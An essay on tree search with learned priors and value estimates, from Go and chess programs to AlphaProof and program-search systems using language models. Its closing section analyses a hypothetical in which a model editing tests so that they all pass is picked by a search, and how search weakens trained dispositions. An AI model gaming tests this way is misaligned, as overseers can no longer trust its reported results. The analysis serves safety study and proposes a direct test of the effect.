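In Go, the Gumbel method multiplies Q by 50 plus the largest visit count. With one visit per move, the multiplier is 51, so a Q difference of 0.1 outweighs a prior ratio of 160 to 1. The value estimate therefore has nearly full control over the choice among searched moves from the start, whereas PUCT gives it little control at such small budgets. In the Gumbel method, the prior mainly determines which moves get searched.

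The training target no longer uses visit counts. It is computed by adding the same multiple of Q to the logarithms of the priors and converting the results back to probabilities. For an unvisited move, Q is an estimate of the policy's average value, so the move's prior rises if the searched moves turn out worse than average. Suppose the search in the example evaluates only the first two moves, and the value network correctly estimates the position at 0.2. The third move's target is then about 0.88, while a visit-count target would be 0.

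Danihelka and colleagues trained programs for 9×9 Go with between 2 and 200 simulations per move and tested them all with 800. MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer, but Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned with 2. With 400 simulations, the Gumbel versions were at least as strong as MuZero in full-size Go and about as strong as AlphaZero in chess. These results fit the explanation that visit counts are poor targets mainly when there are few simulations relative to the number of legal moves.

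### Particle search in training

At each position, Particle MCTS samples moves for its parallel paths from a Gumbel-style improved policy, flattened slightly so that more paths differ. If two paths reach the same new position, it merges them.

Oren and colleagues used it to train an AlphaZero-style program. With four paths per step, the program learned more from the same number of game positions than one trained with the Gumbel search, but it also evaluated four times as many paths for each training target. When they cut the number of targets to a quarter, so that both programs used the same computation, the two learned at about the same rate. In this test, then, the benefit came from searching more per target.

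### Playing with more simulations than in training

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* trained a network with 300 to 800 simulations per move, then tested it with up to 100,000 against the chess engine Stockfish 13.

| Simulations per move | Elo rating | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 140 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 40 |

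The program kept improving at 125 times its largest training budget, though more and more slowly. The longest searches followed up to 16 paths at once, which may have weakened its play somewhat.

Training with very few simulations can still limit how well the network plays. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) trained Go networks with 200, 400 and 800 simulations and tested each with 200 and 800. It concludes that 200 simulations produced poor play in training, which made the network hard to improve. Gumbel MuZero, by contrast, learned from 2 simulations and played with 800. The training and playing budgets can therefore differ greatly, as long as the training searches are good enough to improve the policy.

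A larger search budget makes smaller value differences matter. The chess program uses a fixed c of 1.5. Suppose a move has a prior of 0.02 and a value 0.01 higher than every other move's. At 800 simulations it gets 2.5% of the visits, so each round of training barely raises its prior. At 100,000 it gets 54%, and the program plays it. Training gives the policy almost no information about differences this small, but they decide moves in a long search. Whether that improves play depends on whether the value estimates are accurate to 0.01.

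A long search also reaches positions that are rare in training. Trudeau notes that AlphaZero starts every training game from the initial position and varies its play mainly in the first moves, so it trains on few unusual positions from later in the game. He instead started some games from an archive of previously visited positions, and the program learned from fewer examples in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. The chess system starts about half its games this way. It also trains more often on positions where the search changed the policy's probabilities substantially, and so where the prior can learn most from the value estimates.

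## Applying the calculation to search with language models

A language model can replace the policy network in a PUCT search. The search then chooses among proof steps, reasoning steps or whole programs that the model has written. In the textbook form given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the prior is the model's own probability for a step. *Policy of Thoughts* (2026) also takes the prior from the policy, and its Q is the average reward of the finished attempts below a step. The half-share formula applies unchanged to such a system.

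### The estimate at 16 to 256 simulations

Language models are slow, so a search with one may run only a few dozen simulations. In this table, c is 1.25. The second column is for two options, the better of which has a prior of 0.1 and a value 0.2 higher than its rival's. The last two columns give the smallest prior at which the search tries an option at all, assuming that one rival has the rest of the prior and nearly all the visits.

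| Simulations | Better option's share | Gap needed if its prior is very small | Smallest prior tried, starting value equal to the rival's | Smallest prior tried, starting value 0.3 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20% | 0.63 | 6% | 12% |
| 64 | 41% | 0.31 | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| 256 | 67% | 0.16 | 0.4% | 1.9% |

At 16 to 64 simulations, then, a scorer that rates one option 0.2 above another does not overturn a strong preference of the model.

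If a checker returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value gap is 1, and the formula predicts that the value estimate takes over from the prior after about six simulations. This assumes the search has already tried the successful option. If that option has a prior of 0.01 and its rival keeps failing, the search first tries it after about 100 simulations, and it needs about 100 more to become the most visited. A program that stops at the first success avoids only the second of these delays.

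### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe its search. The options are tactics, short commands that each advance a proof. A network with three billion parameters proposes tactics and also estimates how many steps remain. The search converts an estimate of T remaining steps into

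Q = 0.99^(T − 1)

so Q is 1 for a proof that needs one more step and about 0.91 for one that needs ten. A gap of 0.2 is large on this scale, roughly the difference between a proof of 5 steps and one of 28.

The settings differ greatly from those of the board-game programs. Hubert and colleagues list a policy temperature of 200, compared with Lc0's 1.36. At that temperature, a tactic with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.999, and one with probability 0.001 gets 0.966. The exploration constant starts at 0.001 and grows with the logarithm of the visits to the position, using a base of 3,200.

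The next table shows the results of the half-share formula for these two tactics. The last column uses the original probabilities and c fixed at 1.25.

| Visits to the position | c | λ | Gap that overturns the prior | The same with c = 1.25 and no flattening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.006 | 0.0016 | 0.0001 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.0032 | 0.0002 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.0086 | 0.0006 | 0.071 |
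| 4,000 | 0.81 | 0.013 | 0.0009 | 0.036 |
| 16,000 | 1.79 | 0.014 | 0.0009 | 0.018 |

One proof step changes the value estimate by about 0.009 when ten steps remain. A difference of a tenth of a step is therefore enough to outweigh a 900-fold difference in the model's probabilities, even in a short search.

The table also shows that λ rises with the number of visits, whereas it falls when c is fixed. AlphaProof's c grows faster than √N until a position has about 12,500 visits, so up to that point a longer search spreads its visits more evenly. This barely increases the prior's influence, because the bonus is nearly the same for every tactic.

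The starting value of an untried tactic matters more than its prior. AlphaProof assumes that an untried tactic leaves 32 more steps than the network's estimate for the current position. If that estimate is ten steps and the first tactic tried matches it, the second tactic starts 0.25 behind and gets its first visit after about 85 visits to the position. (If the program rescales the weights of six tactics to sum to 1, which the published formula does not show, the figure is about 290.) At the first choice, no tactic has been visited, every bonus is zero and all the scores are equal, so a tie-break decides the order. Most positions in a search of a few hundred simulations get fewer than 85 visits, so the search stays with the first tactic it tried there unless the estimate for that tactic gets much worse.

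### Where AlphaProof's policy has its influence

The policy affects the search mainly by supplying the candidates. AlphaProof draws a batch of six tactics when it first expands a position, discards those that Lean rejects, and merges those that lead to the same result. It draws another batch of six when the number of earlier batches is at most 0.01 × N^0.6, where N is the number of visits to the position. If the first expansion counts as one batch, the second comes at about 2,150 visits, the third at 6,800 and the fourth at 13,400.

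AlphaProof also runs one search per problem, without committing to any step along the way. Its simulation budgets, such as the 4,000 used in many of the tests and the 250 to 16,000 used in training, therefore cover a whole proof, and only the root gets that many visits. With 4,000 simulations, the search draws at most 12 tactics at the root and six at nearly every other position. A tactic with a probability of 0.01 has a 6% chance of appearing among six independent draws and an 11% chance among twelve.

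In *NanoProof*, an open program built on the same design, Kripner and Straka (2026) found that repeated draws of the same tactic shortened the list of candidates at 32% of positions, sometimes to a single tactic. They then limited how many candidates could begin with the same token. With 16 simulations, this raised the share of competition problems solved by 2.0 percentage points, averaged over three checkpoints of one training run. The same network supplied the values, so the gain came from changing which tactics reached the search.

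Lean removes invalid tactics during the search and ends the search when a proof is complete, so one verified proof is enough, whatever its visit count. Lean does not contribute a score to Q. The learned estimate of the remaining steps affects only which branches the search explores.

On a collection of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of computation on one of Google's TPU chips and 43.7% with 12 hours, 360 times as much. Training the network further on variants of each problem raised the share to 53.9% but took 50 TPU-days per problem. Hubert and colleagues also compared versions of the network from different stages of training. The final version solved about 30% of the problems with 300 simulations, and earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more simulations, so search did not make up for a weaker network.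 However, the policy and the value estimate improved together, so the comparison does not show which of them limited the earlier versions.

### Program search

Some systems use PUCT to decide which existing program a language model should rewrite next. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). ERA runs each program, scores it on a task such as forecasting hospital admissions, and adds it to a tree. The value is the program's rank by test score. The prior is the same for every program, one divided by the number of programs, and c is 1.

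With equal priors, the half-share budget is zero: the higher-ranked program leads from the start. The bonus still spreads the rewriting over several programs, but less and less as the tree grows. Suppose that ranks run from 0 to 1 and that the tree holds 500 programs with ten ancestors each on average. ERA counts a visit for a program and for each of its ancestors, which makes 5,500 in total, and a program that the model has not yet rewritten gets a bonus of

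√5,500 / (500 · 2) = 0.074

Only programs in about the top 7% can then compete with the best one. A program's bonus shrinks as programs accumulate, unlike an unvisited move's bonus in a board game, so a low-ranked program may never get another chance.

Aygün and colleagues compared ERA, using 128 programs, with the best of 1,000 independent attempts by the same model. The table shows three of the five models. Higher scores are better for combining single-cell data, and lower scores are better for forecasting influenza.

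| Model | Cell data, best of 1,000 | Cell data, ERA | Forecasting, best of 1,000 | Forecasting, ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.631 | 0.655 | 106.6 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5 | 0.674 | 0.667 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.646 | 0.664 | 92.4 | 72.7 |

ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons across the five models, all except GPT-5 on the cell data. Each entry is the best of three runs, and scores typically vary between runs by about 0.01 on the cell data and 1 point on forecasting, so some of the differences are no larger than this variation. Both methods return the program with the highest test score, so the table measures the benefit of building on earlier programs and not the influence of the evaluator. The model still matters when the evaluator is fixed. Under ERA, forecasting scores ranged from 72.7 to 93.1 depending on the model, a spread as large as the biggest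 improvement from switching to ERA.

TTT-Discover also trains the model during the search. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, use a rule inspired by PUCT to choose eight earlier solutions at each of 50 training steps. The model makes 64 attempts to improve each solution and then trains on the results, for a total of 25,600 attempts. A solution's value is the best reward among the attempts that started from it, and its prior depends on its rank by reward. Both terms therefore come from the evaluator, so the calculated weight of the "prior" would not reflect the language model's preferences.

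On a task of writing fast GPU code, TTT-Discover's best program ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the fastest human entry and 5,390 for the best of 25,600 independent attempts. TTT-Discover and the independent attempts differed both in how starting points were chosen and in the model's weights, so the results don't show how much of the speedup came from search and how much from training.

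*Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses and tunes machine-learning methods. The program gives equal priors to the settings under each method, and it takes the priors of the methods themselves from a statistical model fitted to earlier results. As that model becomes more reliable, it also proposes more of the new settings, and the language model proposes fewer.

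### Where the comparison with board games breaks down

Unlike search in most board-game programs, search over text can try only the options sampled from the language model.

The prior is often flat across the sampled options. AlphaProof nearly removes the prior, and ERA removes it completely. *Branch2Skill* (2026), which searches over reasoning steps, gives the options from one expansion equal priors when the model's probabilities are unavailable. Even with a flat prior, the model's preferences influence the search because they have already determined which options are on the list. If two of six sampled steps express the same idea in different words, that idea gets two shares of the bonus.

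Few of these papers isolate the effect of a learned prior. The clearest figure comes from *ScreenSearch* (2026), a program that explores computer applications. In a test on the text editor Notepad, replacing a uniform prior with a learned one raised the number of new frontier states from 10.00 to 14.33. That prior came from a diffusion model, so the result applies to language models only by analogy.

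The value estimate comes from more varied sources than in games. In *Branch2Skill*, the model that writes a step also scores its progress. *Aristotle* (2025), a theorem prover, uses the same model and nearly the same prompt for policy and value. If such a model overrates an argument, the argument can get both a high prior and a high Q, and shifting control from the prior to Q does not correct the error. A test suite or a separately trained scorer may make different mistakes, but the scorer's values can be unreliable for options unlike those in its training data.

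The returned result also depends less on visits. ERA and TTT-Discover return the solution with the highest score, so an option can win with a single attempt. TTT-Discover also passes the maximum score, not the average, up the tree. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) describes the same rule for its program searches. Later evaluations can lower an average but not a maximum, so a faulty high score keeps attracting new attempts, and the search is more likely to select options whose value is overestimated.

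Training can differ too. AlphaZero's policy learns from visit counts, but AlphaProof's policy learns only from the tactics in verified proofs and disproofs, so failed attempts do not enter its training data, however many visits they received.

### Do trained dispositions or the evaluator govern behavior?

Developers train language models to have certain dispositions, such as refusing harmful requests or not cheating on tests. One view is that these dispositions still govern behavior when a search is added, because every option comes from the trained model. The opposing view is that the evaluator governs behavior once the search is large, because it picks the highest-scoring of many options. The evidence from games fits the second view at the root of a long search. AlphaProof's earlier networks fit the first, because more search could not make up for their shortcomings, but neither result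 concerns a disposition such as honesty.

We can use the calculation to find when each view would be right. Suppose a model must repair a program. An honest repair passes 80% of the tests, while editing the tests makes all of them pass, and the evaluator does not notice the edit. The gap is 0.2 in favor of cheating. Training has made cheating rare, and the table gives the chance that it appears at least once among independent attempts.

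| Probability of cheating per attempt | 6 attempts | 24 attempts | 25,600 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 21% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.24% | 92% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0006% | 0.0024% | 2.5% |

If the program returns the highest-scoring attempt, these are also the chances that it returns a cheating one, because any score advantage from cheating is enough, however small. If the probability of cheating is 1 in 10,000 per attempt, the model's disposition determines the result at six or 24 attempts, and the evaluator determines it at 25,600. At 1 in a million, the disposition determines the result in most searches of any size in the table.

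The value gap between cheating and the honest repair matters if the program instead uses PUCT with the model's probabilities and plays the most-visited option. With c = 1.25, cheating needs about 156 simulations to get half the visits at a gap of 0.2, and 2,500 at a gap of 0.05. Even then, the search must first have tried it. At 64 simulations, the program would still play the honest repair, which the model prefers, even with cheating on the list. Flattening the prior, as AlphaProof does, would remove almost all of that protection.

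Searching step by step gives the evaluator much more power than choosing among complete attempts. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the model gives each the probability 0.1 after the previous one. A single attempt produces the whole plan once in ten billion tries. A search that draws six options at every step has a 47% chance of drawing the right one each time. If the evaluator always selects the right step when it is drawn, the search completes the plan with a probability of 0.47 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 2,000, using only 60 draws. Training that only makes each step unlikely is therefore weak protection against such a search. If one necessary step has a probability of 1 in a million, the chance of completing the plan drops to about 1 in 150 million, so a strong disposition against a single step can be enough. The evaluator must also be able to score progress in an unfinished plan,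 because scores for complete plans alone cannot guide the search towards the right steps.

These figures assume that the model's probabilities stay fixed. In ERA the model is given the program it is rewriting, so if a program that bends the rules slightly scores well, later attempts start from it and may bend them further. TTT-Discover trains the model itself towards high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. This training can gradually replace the model's original disposition with one the evaluator rewards, at a rate that depends on the penalty.

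The published measurements cover how many problems these systems solve, how good their programs are and how many new states they reach. The half-share budgets for these systems are calculated from a rule tested mainly in games, and the cheating example is hypothetical. A direct test would pair a model that has a known disposition with an evaluator that rewards violating it, and record how often the search returns a violation as the number of simulations grows. Repeating the search with the same candidates and equal priors would show how much protection came from the prior, and logging the candidates would show how often the model proposed a violation.
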